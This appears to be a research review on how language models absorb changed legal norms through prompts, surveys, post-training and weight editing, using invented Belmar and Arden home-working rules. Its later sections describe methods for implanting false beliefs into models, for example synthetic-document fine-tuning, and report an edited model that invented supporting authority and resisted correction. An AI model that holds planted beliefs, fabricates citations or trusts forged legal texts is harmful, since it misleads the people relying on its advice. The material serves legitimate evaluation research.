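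Belmar's statistics office would still need a survey in 2026, but it could ask fewer questions and estimate some of the rest. It should ask directly about anything new, because only 17.5% of the system's estimates for questions it had never seen were within 5 points of the survey result. For questions that had appeared in at least two earlier surveys, a trend line through the past results would often do as well.

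Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, used news instead of survey answers. They further trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on a week of coronavirus coverage from one outlet, such as Fox News or the *New York Times*. They then gave it sentences such as "Requiring most businesses to close is ___" and calculated

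score = probability of "necessary" after training on the news ÷ probability before.

The scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of each outlet's audience who chose the matching answer in 2020 surveys, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. These figures combine differences between outlets, questions and weeks, so they don't show how well the method tracks change over time.

In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) studied change over time using 13.6 million posts by 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020. For each week, they trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model without changing its original weights. They attached one adapter at a time to Llama 3 8B and asked the model questions from the polling company YouGov. For several emotions, the weekly results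 correlated strongly with YouGov's surveys.

Emotions rose and fell within weeks at the start of the pandemic, so detecting those changes is little evidence that an adapter would detect a slow change in views of reasonable conduct. Ahnert and colleagues also note that Twitter users differ from the general population and may be performing for an audience.

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. Newer studies, such as those by Saha and Daryani and their colleagues, use current models but vary the year in the prompt instead of training on dated text. No published successor seems to adapt a current model to recent opinion and then ask it to decide new cases.

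### Putting the figures in the prompt

If a current survey exists, a developer can give the model the results. The model then has to work out how they apply to cases the survey did not cover.

The closest evidence comes from the negligence experiment in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, because its prompts state what percentage of people take a precaution. The models assigned much more blame to a person who skipped the precaution when that figure was 90% rather than 10%, so a supplied percentage can change a verdict. But the models' average shift was nearly twice as large as people's, so a model might also give a survey result too much weight.

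Those figures described what people do, whereas a survey of norms usually asks what they approve of. The cases were also invented, so the models had probably not learned a conflicting figure in training. A model told that most people in Belmar now object to flat refusals would have to weigh that against years of training text that treats home working as a favour.

Kim and Lee put real survey answers in prompts to predict a person's missing answers. Given that person's answers to the ten most closely related questions, GPT-4o predicted the missing answer correctly about 70% of the time. This task did not require it to decide whether an employer acted lawfully.

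An evaluator could test a model's judgment by giving it two versions of a Belmar survey that report different levels of support and asking it to decide the same cases under each. Some cases should depend on public opinion, and others on a fixed rule that the survey can't affect. People would decide the same cases using the same figures, and their decisions would show how large a shift to expect from the model.

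### When support rises from 45% to 60%

Suppose the payroll clerk in Belmar now works from home, and her employer installs software that records when she is at her keyboard. She asks her employer to switch it off, but the employer refuses. Two invented surveys, each of 1,000 adults, found 45% support for such monitoring in 2021 and 60% in 2026.

Sampling error can't explain the rise. With random samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so real support probably rose by 11 to 19 points. The survey does not establish that monitoring used to be unreasonable or that it is reasonable now, though a model could easily infer both.

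The total may hide who changed their mind. The figures below produce exactly the same rise.

| Group | Share of adults | Support in 2021 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from home | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| All adults | 100% | 45% | 60% |

Here, monitored workers are as opposed as they were in 2021, and all of the change comes from people whom the practice does not affect. A court would have to decide whether to interpret "reasonably" according to the views of the whole community or to give extra weight to the views of monitored workers.

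The survey question was also about monitoring in general. Someone might support monitoring in a call centre but think it excessive for a payroll clerk whose work is easy to check. Belmar's code also doesn't set 50% support as the threshold for a reasonable practice. People can disapprove of an employer's practice and still consider it within the range of reasonable choices, so monitoring may already have been lawful in 2021.

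If the refusal happened in 2023, between the surveys, the level of support at the time is also uncertain. A straight line between the surveys gives 51% for that year, but if opinion changed only after a widely reported data theft in 2025, support in 2023 was still about 45%.

A prompt that contains only "60% support monitoring" doesn't give the model enough context. The developer should at least include the question's exact wording, the survey dates, the population surveyed and the results for the groups most affected. The developer also needs to explain what role public opinion plays in the legal test.

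### Is reasonableness a fact about people or a judgment about conduct?

On the empirical view, the reasonable person's standards are those of real people, so a reliable survey is direct evidence of the norm. *The Generative Reasonable Person* traces this view to an 1837 English case that used the standard of a man of ordinary prudence. The best argument for this view is that, for the sake of legitimacy, a court should hold people to a standard they could have recognised. Judges are poor guides to that standard because their education and work set them apart from most of the public.

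The article's main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a US case about a television advertisement that appeared to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge held in 1999 that no reasonable person would have taken it as a genuine offer. She had no evidence of how teenagers, the advertisement's target audience, understood it, so on the empirical view she answered a factual question by intuition.

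On the normative view, "reasonable" describes how people should behave, and most of them may fall short. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". If every shipping company leaves out a safety device to save money, a survey of common practice will make the omission look reasonable, and negligence law based on such surveys would be weakest where a whole industry is careless.

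A later test that bears Hand's name makes the contrast clear. It treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the loss the accident would cause. A $100 guard rail that removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury saves an expected $500. Under this test, leaving it out is negligent however few people install one.

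The normative view also protects minorities. A majority can accept a practice because the burden falls on others, as in the monitoring example. Feminist legal scholars have long argued that the supposedly neutral "reasonable person" was in practice a reasonable man.

Supporters of the empirical view can reply that a judge who rejects public opinion may be substituting personal preference. *The Generative Reasonable Person* suggests as a compromise that courts may depart from public opinion but should say so openly. This would not resolve the dispute, but it would keep courts from presenting value judgments as facts about ordinary people.

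Many people seem to combine the two views. Patel and colleagues describe a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who asked more than 200 people about quantities such as the length of a building delay. The amount they considered reasonable tended to fall between the amounts they thought average and ideal. If people judge this way, a norm can change because behaviour changes or because ideals do, and a survey that asks only about support may miss either change.

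Whether a survey can change the correct answer depends on the legal test. A rule against advertising that misleads reasonable consumers depends largely on what consumers understand, so a new survey can change the answer. Under the Hand test, a survey can't change it unless it also provides information about costs or risks. Negligence and contract law often combine both kinds of test, and a survey then supplies only part of the answer. For Belmar, a developer would need to find out from the courts how much public opinion counts before telling a model to follow it.

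### Old surveys and the wrong respondents

Even when a question clearly depends on public understanding, the available survey may be too old. When the US Federal Trade Commission was reviewing its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey about 25 years old, according to *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Manufacturing had since spread across many more countries, and consumers may have come to expect something different from the label.

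The article proposes asking a model first to find out whether a new survey is worth paying for. In a quick trial, GPT-4.5 called the label misleading for bicycles assembled in California with Chinese frames. But that answer doesn't show which decade's consumers it reflects. If the model learned mostly from older text, its answer would match the old survey because both are out of date, and the agency might then decide it didn't need a new one.

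A recent survey can also be unrepresentative. The General Social Survey's response rate fell to 17% in 2021, compared with an average of 72%. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that answer less often, but this doesn't help if the people who answer hold different opinions from others in the same group. Of the people Patel and colleagues asked for reasonable amounts, 59% had at least a bachelor's degree, a far higher share than among US adults generally.

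Using a model can add to the imbalance. The models in that study were slightly closer to respondents who were older, white, male or more educated, and Kim and Lee's system predicted the answers of racial minorities and poorer people less accurately. As more people ask chatbots what is acceptable, even a well-designed survey may partly measure views that the models have influenced.

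## When does a model keep to its trained norm despite the one it is given?

A statute, court decision or survey result in the prompt changes a model's judgment only if it overrides what the model learned in training. When the two conflict, the model may follow the prompt, keep to its trained norm, or quote the supplied norm and then decide by the trained one. Most experiments on such conflicts use facts such as capital cities, because it is easy to write a false one and check the answer. These experiments help to identify what makes a model follow the prompt or its training, but their percentages don't apply to law. There are fewer experiments on values and legal doctrine, and they show that training after pretraining can matter a great deal.

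### Ignorance can look like obedience

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model that answers Warsaw rather than London is relying on its training instead of the prompt. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the trained answer 24% of the time on average. The rate was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders.

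Part of that difference comes from missing knowledge. Even without a false statement in the prompt, many of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no trained answer to keep to. Similarly, a model that readily accepts Arden's 30-day rule may never have learned any rule about home working in Arden. An evaluator should therefore first ask the model about the case without the amendment, and count the result as a conflict only if that first answer applies the old rule.

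### Strong memories and plausible texts

Larger models in the experiment gave their trained answer more often (the correlation with size was 0.53). In 17 of the 31 models, the trained answer was also harder to override for countries that people write about more, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. If the same is true of norms, a rule repeated in decades of textbooks could be hard to override in a large model, and an obscure rule might be almost as hard.

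How the supplied text is written also matters. Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made all 31 models rely more on the prompt, by a median of 19 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) explains two seemingly contradictory older results by the quality of the evidence. Models kept the trained answer 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment that only swapped names in a passage, but followed the prompt 96% of the time in a later one with fluently written counter-evidence. A developer would therefore probably do better to supply the full text of Arden's amendment with an explanation than a single line saying that employers must now give reasons.

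In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied both the task and the plausibility of the text. They first identified claims on which a model's answer stayed the same across several wordings. They then gave the model passages that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For the grooves on Phobos, one of Mars's moons, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller models, again only on facts.

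Passages that contradicted what the models had learned made little difference when the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question. All the models did worse with such passages when they had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

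The difference between copying and answering resembles the difference between a surface answer and a changed judgment. The last result shows a separate problem, where a supplied text affects an answer it should not. If a developer leaves the 2026 amendment in the prompt for a question about March 2019, telling the model to disregard it may not keep it from affecting the answer.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a legal text is valid. A statute binds because a legislature passed it, however odd its content. A rule that turns an employer's silence into consent may look implausible to a model trained on texts in which employers decide such things, while a competent forgery may look normal. Neither Fouilhé and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues varied who had issued the text, so their results don't show whether a model gives an official gazette more weight than a user's claim. In tests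 by Molfetta and colleagues, larger models trusted falsified legal documents more, which is not encouraging.

### Old and new norms in the same prompt

Retrieved documents often contradict each other as well as the model's training. Sun and colleagues summarise earlier findings that models tend to give the answer that more documents support, and to favour documents that match what they learned in training. They also cite a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, in which models updated their answers more reliably with realistic documents than in artificial tests, but were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the prompt, even in passing.

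Mentions of old rules are hard to avoid in legal texts. Commentary on an amendment usually starts by explaining the previous rule, and Belmar's highest court had to describe its 2008 ruling to overrule it. Version filtering would remove the old statute from the results but not these passages.

A large number of documents in the prompt can override a model's training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2022 experiment in which models gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time when the prompt held 50 to 100 passages. But if a norm changed last month, one document may state the new version while dozens state the old one, so a model that prefers the majority view would favour the old norm.

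### Longer prompts and different wordings

To test the effect of length, Fouilhé and colleagues put unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this text to prompts for Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, raised the share of answers based on the prompt from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, this text often lowered that share, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral-3. When the added text was a list of true capitals of other countries, the Pythia models relied less on the false statement as the list grew to 1,024 tokens.

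The context around the supplied text therefore seems to matter at least as much as the text's length. Even the longest version was only a few pages, much shorter than many prompts that contain retrieved law.

The wording of the question had the largest effect, changing the rate of trained answers by up to 95 percentage points in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 80. The 95-point difference was for Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence starting "Of course, the capital of". An evaluator who tries only one wording could therefore report almost any rate of compliance with the prompt.

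### How post-training can make a value harder to override

Steerability is a model's ability to act on a perspective when told to. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what happens to it when a developer trains a model towards one side of a disagreement about values. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that favour opposing values, such as personal autonomy and the interests of the group. The questions covered six such oppositions, and they trained a separate copy of the model towards each side of every opposition.

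They then asked unseen questions in three ways. In the default version, they gave no perspective. In the steering version, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it, even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. In the recognition version, they asked only which answer matched the principle. The table shows Llama-3.1's averages over the twelve copies.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After further training on recognition |
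|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed the principle, whichever side it favoured | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised the answer that fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first 50% results from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions. The 0.9% is the share of questions on which the model picked each side when told to. By this measure, a model that always picks its trained side fails every question, even though it gives the requested answer half the time. But it would give that answer without any instruction, so the principle in the prompt has no effect on its choice.

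The loss was nearly the same for questions about work and family, two topics kept out of training. The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. On a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested view and 4 means neutral, answers for the side that training opposed fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. So a model could write in favour of a view and still choose against it when given two options. An evaluator who asked Belmar's model for an essay on the 2024 ruling could easily miss this.

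Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise which answer fitted the principle. Further training on recognition alone restored both recognition and steerability, while leaving the default mostly in place. This suggests the model failed more because it could no longer identify what the opposing view required than because it refused to comply. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. Steerability averaged 95% after retraining, but this figure is less certain because many of the retrained models put little probability on either answer letter. In the five models without this problem, steerability also averaged 95%.

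Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with American survey questions on which two groups hold opposite majority views. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% on politics and from 42% to 32% on religion. These losses are smaller, partly because the model was already hard to steer on these topics. This version comes closest to testing a community norm, but its religion test has only 50 questions.

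The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. The strength of the training also mattered. When the researchers used a form of preference training on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% at the gentlest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest. Post-training does not always make models less responsive to the prompt. In the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, the rate of trained answers was 12.7 points lower in post-trained Qwen3 models than in the versions without post-training. The rate was 20.9 points higher in Ministral-3's standard assistant and 5.0 points lower in its reasoning version.

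Given these results, training a model only on Belmar's current view of home working might give it the right default for 2026 but stop it from applying the 2008 ruling to questions about March 2019. Training the model to match each verdict to its period might prevent this, though Dierking and colleagues tested opposing values, not successive norms.

### Does having to reason from doctrine constrain the decision?

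Judges have to justify their decisions with legal doctrine, the concepts and tests that courts have developed for applying the law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* whether the same obligation keeps a language model from following a bias from its training.

The test used 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. For each case, the models received the court's own summary of the facts and generated a judgment, with reasons, on whether the state had violated the right. This tests an open-textured standard, because a restriction must be "necessary in a democratic society" to be lawful.

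In one condition, the prompt set out the court's four steps: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. Four other conditions added material from the court's guide to its case law. The software chose this material by similarity, through a graph of doctrinal concepts, or by both methods. In the last condition, GPT-5 first merged the material from both methods into an outline of the questions to answer. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that matched the court's.

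| What the model received | All seven models | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73 | 64 | 77 | 85 |
| Facts and the four steps | 75 | 77 | 77 | 92 |
| Similar passages | 80 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Concept graph | 87 | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Both, side by side | 90 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| Both, merged into an outline | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 |

Telling the models to reason through the four steps added a statistically insignificant 2 percentage points and did not improve the overall score for their reasoning. Retrieval added 7 to 23 points. Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect, but most of the gain came with additional information about the case law.

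Even the gains from retrieval are uncertain. With only 13 cases, each one changes the score by nearly 8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are the only models whose training ended before the court decided the cases, and for them the merged outline was no better than similar passages alone. The guide dates from 2025, so it may mention some of the tested decisions unless the researchers removed them. After registering their study plan, the researchers also added the condition with only the four steps and the one with the merged outline.

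GPT-5 did much worse when it received similar passages, falling from 85% to 54% at its high reasoning setting. Supplied doctrine can therefore lead a model away from a correct decision. Answers with better-scored reasoning were more often correct, but the score explained little of the variation in outcomes. So a polished justification in doctrinal language is not good evidence that the doctrine determined the decision.

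The experiment also did not directly test whether doctrine constrains a model with a known leaning the other way. A researcher could do this by first finding cases in which a model favours the state, then giving it a stricter test of necessity and checking whether those outcomes change.

### Content policies in the prompt and in the weights

Companies that moderate online posts can train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, on posts that moderators have labelled under a written policy. Because the classifier holds the policy only in its weights, rewriting the document changes nothing until the company relabels examples and trains again. Alternatively, a language model can read the written policy along with each post, so that a new version can take effect at once.

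Borderline posts show whether a classifier applies the policy it is given. Suppose a forum for employees in Belmar bans "abuse of named managers", and its owner then adds that harsh criticism of a manager's decisions is allowed. A threat against a manager should be banned under both versions and a polite complaint allowed under both, so neither tests the classifier. A post that calls a named manager "a petty tyrant who says no without a word of explanation" does, because it should be banned under the first version and allowed under the second. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, it is based on something other than the policy.

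The results of Dierking and colleagues suggest a risk in combining the two designs. If the company trains a model on labels from the old policy and later puts the new policy in its prompt, the model may keep making the old decisions, as Llama-3.1 did with its multiple-choice answers. Training on several policies, each shown with the decisions it requires, might keep a classifier responsive to the policy in its prompt. This would be similar to the training on recognition, but the suggestion is an inference from an experiment on values.

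A classifier without such training may still respond weakly if the new wording is vague. Chen and Zhang found that past cases guided moderation decisions better than written guidelines did in most communities. Yao and colleagues found that the cases shown beside an unchanged refund policy could reverse a decision on a borderline request. Rewriting a policy will therefore probably matter most when the new text settles a specific kind of case, as the forum's addition does. Replacing "abuse" with "unreasonable abuse" might change very little. In none of these experiments was a moderation policy rewritten and the same borderline posts run through both kinds of classifier, so the results don't show how large the difference is.

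### Can a model apply a norm without believing it?

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train models to treat any claim in a marked part of the prompt as their own knowledge. They counted a model as believing a claim if its answer relied on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. They used false claims, such as "New York City is the capital of Canada", and worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model.

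The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that treated many claims as true, with each claim placed in the prompt before its document. Before this training, the model met their criterion on only 9% of simple questions, and when it did go along with a claim, it nearly always said that the claim came from the prompt. On claims it had never seen, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The trained model accepted a claim less readily when a user disputed it, and it still tended to attribute the claim to the prompt when the claim concerned events dated after the training cutoff.

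A good answer should often name the prompt as the source of a norm, although doing the same for a fact may be a sign that the model doesn't accept the fact. A Belmar lawyer can tell a client that an unexplained refusal is unlawful in Arden without approving of the rule or thinking it applies at home. In the same way, a model can answer, "Under the section you supplied, in force since 1 January 2026, the request counts as granted." The clerk can check that source, and her employer's lawyer can dispute whether it applies. If the text is forged or out of date, the answer at least shows where the error came from.

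Attribution also helps to keep norms apart. A model that applies Arden's amendment because the prompt contains it has no reason to apply it to Belmar or to March 2019, but it may apply the amendment more widely if it treats it as its own knowledge. In one answer that Sutradhar and Roger reproduce, the trained model invented supporting authority for the false claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. A model that did this when giving legal advice would fabricate citations.

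One objection is that a model can use attribution to avoid committing to the norm it is given. It could say "according to your document" and then decide by its trained norm, or abandon the document as soon as a user objects. Another objection is that some parts of a norm require judgment. Counting to day 30 requires no view about employers, but deciding whether "we like people in the office" is a written business reason does. A model could cite the amendment correctly and still interpret "business reason" as generously as if it were following its older training text. Under Belmar's standard of reasonableness, this problem affects the whole decision.

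### Telling faithful application from recitation

The most direct test changes the supplied norm and keeps the facts the same, as *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* does. If the evaluator raises Arden's limit from 30 days to 45, the employer's refusal of the warehouse supervisor's request should become valid, because the employer gave its reason on day 40. A model that only recites the norm will quote the new limit but still call the refusal invalid. If the employer never gave a reason, the refusal should stay invalid under both limits, so a model can't pass by changing its verdict whenever the text changes.

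The evaluator should also remove the amendment and ask again. If the model still finds the refusal invalid, it didn't need the amendment to reach that verdict. If it reverts to the old rule, the test is better evidence that the model follows the text it is given, because the amendment had to override a trained norm. Naming the source in the answer helps the user but doesn't count towards passing, since a model can do that whether or not the amendment changed its verdict.

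Sun and colleagues found that a model's own knowledge can also bias it when it grades other models' answers, as Cymbler and colleagues warned. For Arden, a fixed answer key for each version of the rule avoids this bias.

For Belmar, the evaluator could alter the reasoning of the 2024 decision. In one version, the court says that a preference for presence is never enough, and in the other, that it is enough if the employer has first discussed it with the employee. If only one of two employers held that discussion, the model should find against both under the first version and judge them differently under the second. Cases further from the court's example would need verdicts from several Belmar lawyers, and where the lawyers disagree, the model's answer should show that the question is open.

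## Can a single changed norm be written into the weights?

A norm supplied in the prompt applies only while the prompt is there, so a developer who wants the model to apply Arden's amendment for every user without supplying the text each time has to change the model itself. Several methods do this for one claim at a time. Overwriting a single association often changes little more than the model's answer to one wording of a question. Training on thousands of varied documents changes the model much more thoroughly when the claim is a fact, but in the closest test on a norm, an old association survived even though the model's stated view had changed.

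### How the methods work

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The researcher writes the norm as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "an unexplained refusal of home working in Arden", "is" and "lawful". Tracing experiments identify the layer that matters most for recalling such links. The software then records k, the list of numbers that enters this layer when the model has read the last word of the subject. It also computes v, the output that would make the model continue with "unlawful", and changes the layer's weight matrix W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the change is

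new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk).

ROME adjusts this formula to disturb other stored links as little as possible. If a user describes the refusal in different words, which reach the layer as k′, the output moves by only kᵀk′ ÷ kᵀk of the intended correction. If that ratio is 0.3, the output moves by 30% of the correction, which may be too little to change the answer.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, which together form an adapter. The layer's output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 64 holds about 1 million. The developer can remove the adapter or swap it for another. LoRA only determines where the model stores what it learns, so the result depends heavily on the training examples.

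SERAC keeps its edits in a memory outside the model. A scope classifier checks whether an incoming question falls under one of the stored edits. If it does, a second model answers using the edit; otherwise, the original model answers.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts the edit, in this case the changed norm, in the prompt with worked examples of how to apply it. The software selects the examples by similarity.

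Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a given claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then generates ideas for specific documents, writes them and revises them. The developer trains the model being updated on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

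LoRA, SERAC and IKE leave the base weights untouched, while ROME overwrites some of them. Document fine-tuning can either change the base weights or leave them untouched by storing its effect in a LoRA adapter.

### Edited moral judgments and reworded sentences

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested these methods, except document fine-tuning, on moral judgments. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. Each edit replaced the usual description of an act with an odd one, so that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". An edit succeeded if the new word became the model's most likely continuation.

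They then reworded the action or the verb, each in ten ways. They also measured how far the edit changed word probabilities in neighbouring prompts, which describe other acts. The experiments date from 2024 and mainly used GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019.

| | Plain fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
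| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Change in neighbouring prompts (lower is better) | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 | 0.0027 |

ROME's scores are the clearest sign of a surface change. It almost always succeeded on the edited sentence, and usually did when "cheating demonstrates" became "cheating exemplifies". But it mostly failed when the action was described differently, such as "bending the rules during an exam". A person who had changed their mind about cheating would apply the new view to both descriptions. Ripa and Davies took the key vector k from the last token of the action, so a new phrase for the action produces a new k and gets only part of the correction.

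ROME did somewhat better with a larger model. On a set of 30 broader actions per theory, it scored 0.47 on reworded actions with Llama-2-7B and 0.30 with GPT-2 XL.

Ripa and Davies's conclusion that editing methods generally outperform fine-tuning on all measures holds only for their plain fine-tuning, which adjusts a single layer and failed on more than a third of the edited sentences. Even then, IKE disturbed neighbouring prompts about five times as much as plain fine-tuning did. LoRA, also a form of fine-tuning, had higher average scores than every editing method on both kinds of rewording. IKE beat LoRA on reworded actions only for the utilitarian edits, by 0.93 to 0.86. Ripa and Davies acknowledge LoRA's lead and call it the more practical choice.

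They also suggest that models may store moral judgments more diffusely than facts, which would explain why LoRA did best. The experiment can't show this, because they did not run the same methods on factual edits.

Even LoRA's score of 0.86 is weak evidence of a changed judgment, because the model only had to finish a sentence with a particular word. A model that writes "creativity" after "cheating on an exam demonstrates" might still advise a university to fail the student. None of the tests required the model to judge new facts, work out what followed from the new judgment, or respond to objections to it.

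### A harder test, on facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in pretraining. It measures whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents true statements.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups:

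- events after the training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- false versions of recent news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, they compared three methods. The first was prompting, using the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to make the claim convincing. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method that also links a subject to a new object in the weights. The third was document fine-tuning, which trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate.

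**Use in related tasks.** One false claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the real one. Prompting and document fine-tuning both led the model to use most claims in such tasks, although the egregiously false ones were harder to implant. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged.

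The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit changes one link at a time and each claim came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. The researchers had to break those paragraphs into single-sentence edits, and adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently improve the results. The comparison is still relevant to Arden's amendment, which also has several parts that a model has to connect.

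To test whether the model would keep a claim under scrutiny, the researchers told it that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Models fine-tuned on documents abandoned only some of the egregious claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models resist push-back better after document fine-tuning than after their own method, which trains a model to accept claims in the prompt.

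More reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical analysis before answering, and the model switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases.

**Internal representation.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers trained one to separate true from false statements on general knowledge. In models changed by prompting or document fine-tuning, the probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

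Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the implanted claims but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier news. They point out that detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents had a distinctive style, with many words for surprise, that may have left traces.

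### Where document training fails, and what it depends on

Document fine-tuning failed most clearly on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

False claims were easier to teach when the untrained model already gave them a higher probability. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. A developer could therefore estimate how hard a new norm will be to teach by first checking what probability the model gives it.

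Variety in the documents mattered as much for changing the model's judgment. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of instructions used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description taught the model to answer direct questions roughly as well as a varied collection did, but the varied collection worked much better for tasks that involved the claim only indirectly. So a developer who trains on 40,000 rewordings of Arden's amendment may get a model that recites the 30-day rule correctly but ignores it when a user asks about a dismissal.

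The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect, since replacing real institutions with invented ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Even a notice on every document saying that it was false reduced acceptance only of egregious claims. This is a serious problem for law, because if a drafting error turned 30 days into 13 in the synthetic documents, the model would probably learn the wrong figure as readily as the correct one.

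The study has limits as a comparison. One of the researchers had written the original document pipeline, and the team refined it on the Llama 3 70B family, where it worked best. On some measures, results were about 20% lower for Gemma and for Qwen3 without reasoning. Within each family, larger models accepted the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

### Knowing what a court holds and judging accordingly

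All 24 claims that Slocum and colleagues tested were factual, and they list normative beliefs among the things they did not test. This gap matters more for some norms than for others. "Belmar's highest court now holds that a preference for presence is not enough" is a fact about a court, and a model could probably learn it from documents. Judging Belmar's employers by that ruling is a disposition, which the model would have to show in its verdicts on cases not mentioned in the ruling.

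In Arden's case, getting from the fact to the verdict takes little reasoning, because applying a deadline is mostly counting. The results on cakes are encouraging here because a changed fact carried over to software that sets an oven.

But the model had already learned what a good cake is, and only the temperature changed. Belmar's 2024 ruling requires the model to weigh considerations differently in every new combination of facts, giving less weight to an employer's wish to see people at their desks and perhaps more to a long commute. A model could learn the ruling as a fact about Belmar and still weigh these considerations as before.

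One shortcut would be to train the model on documents in which AI systems side with employees. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids such documents because a model trained on them could simply imitate the behaviour they describe. It would then side with the clerk without learning why the old reason is no longer enough, and it might also side with an employee whose demand was absurd.

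### A norm that changed in every answer but not underneath

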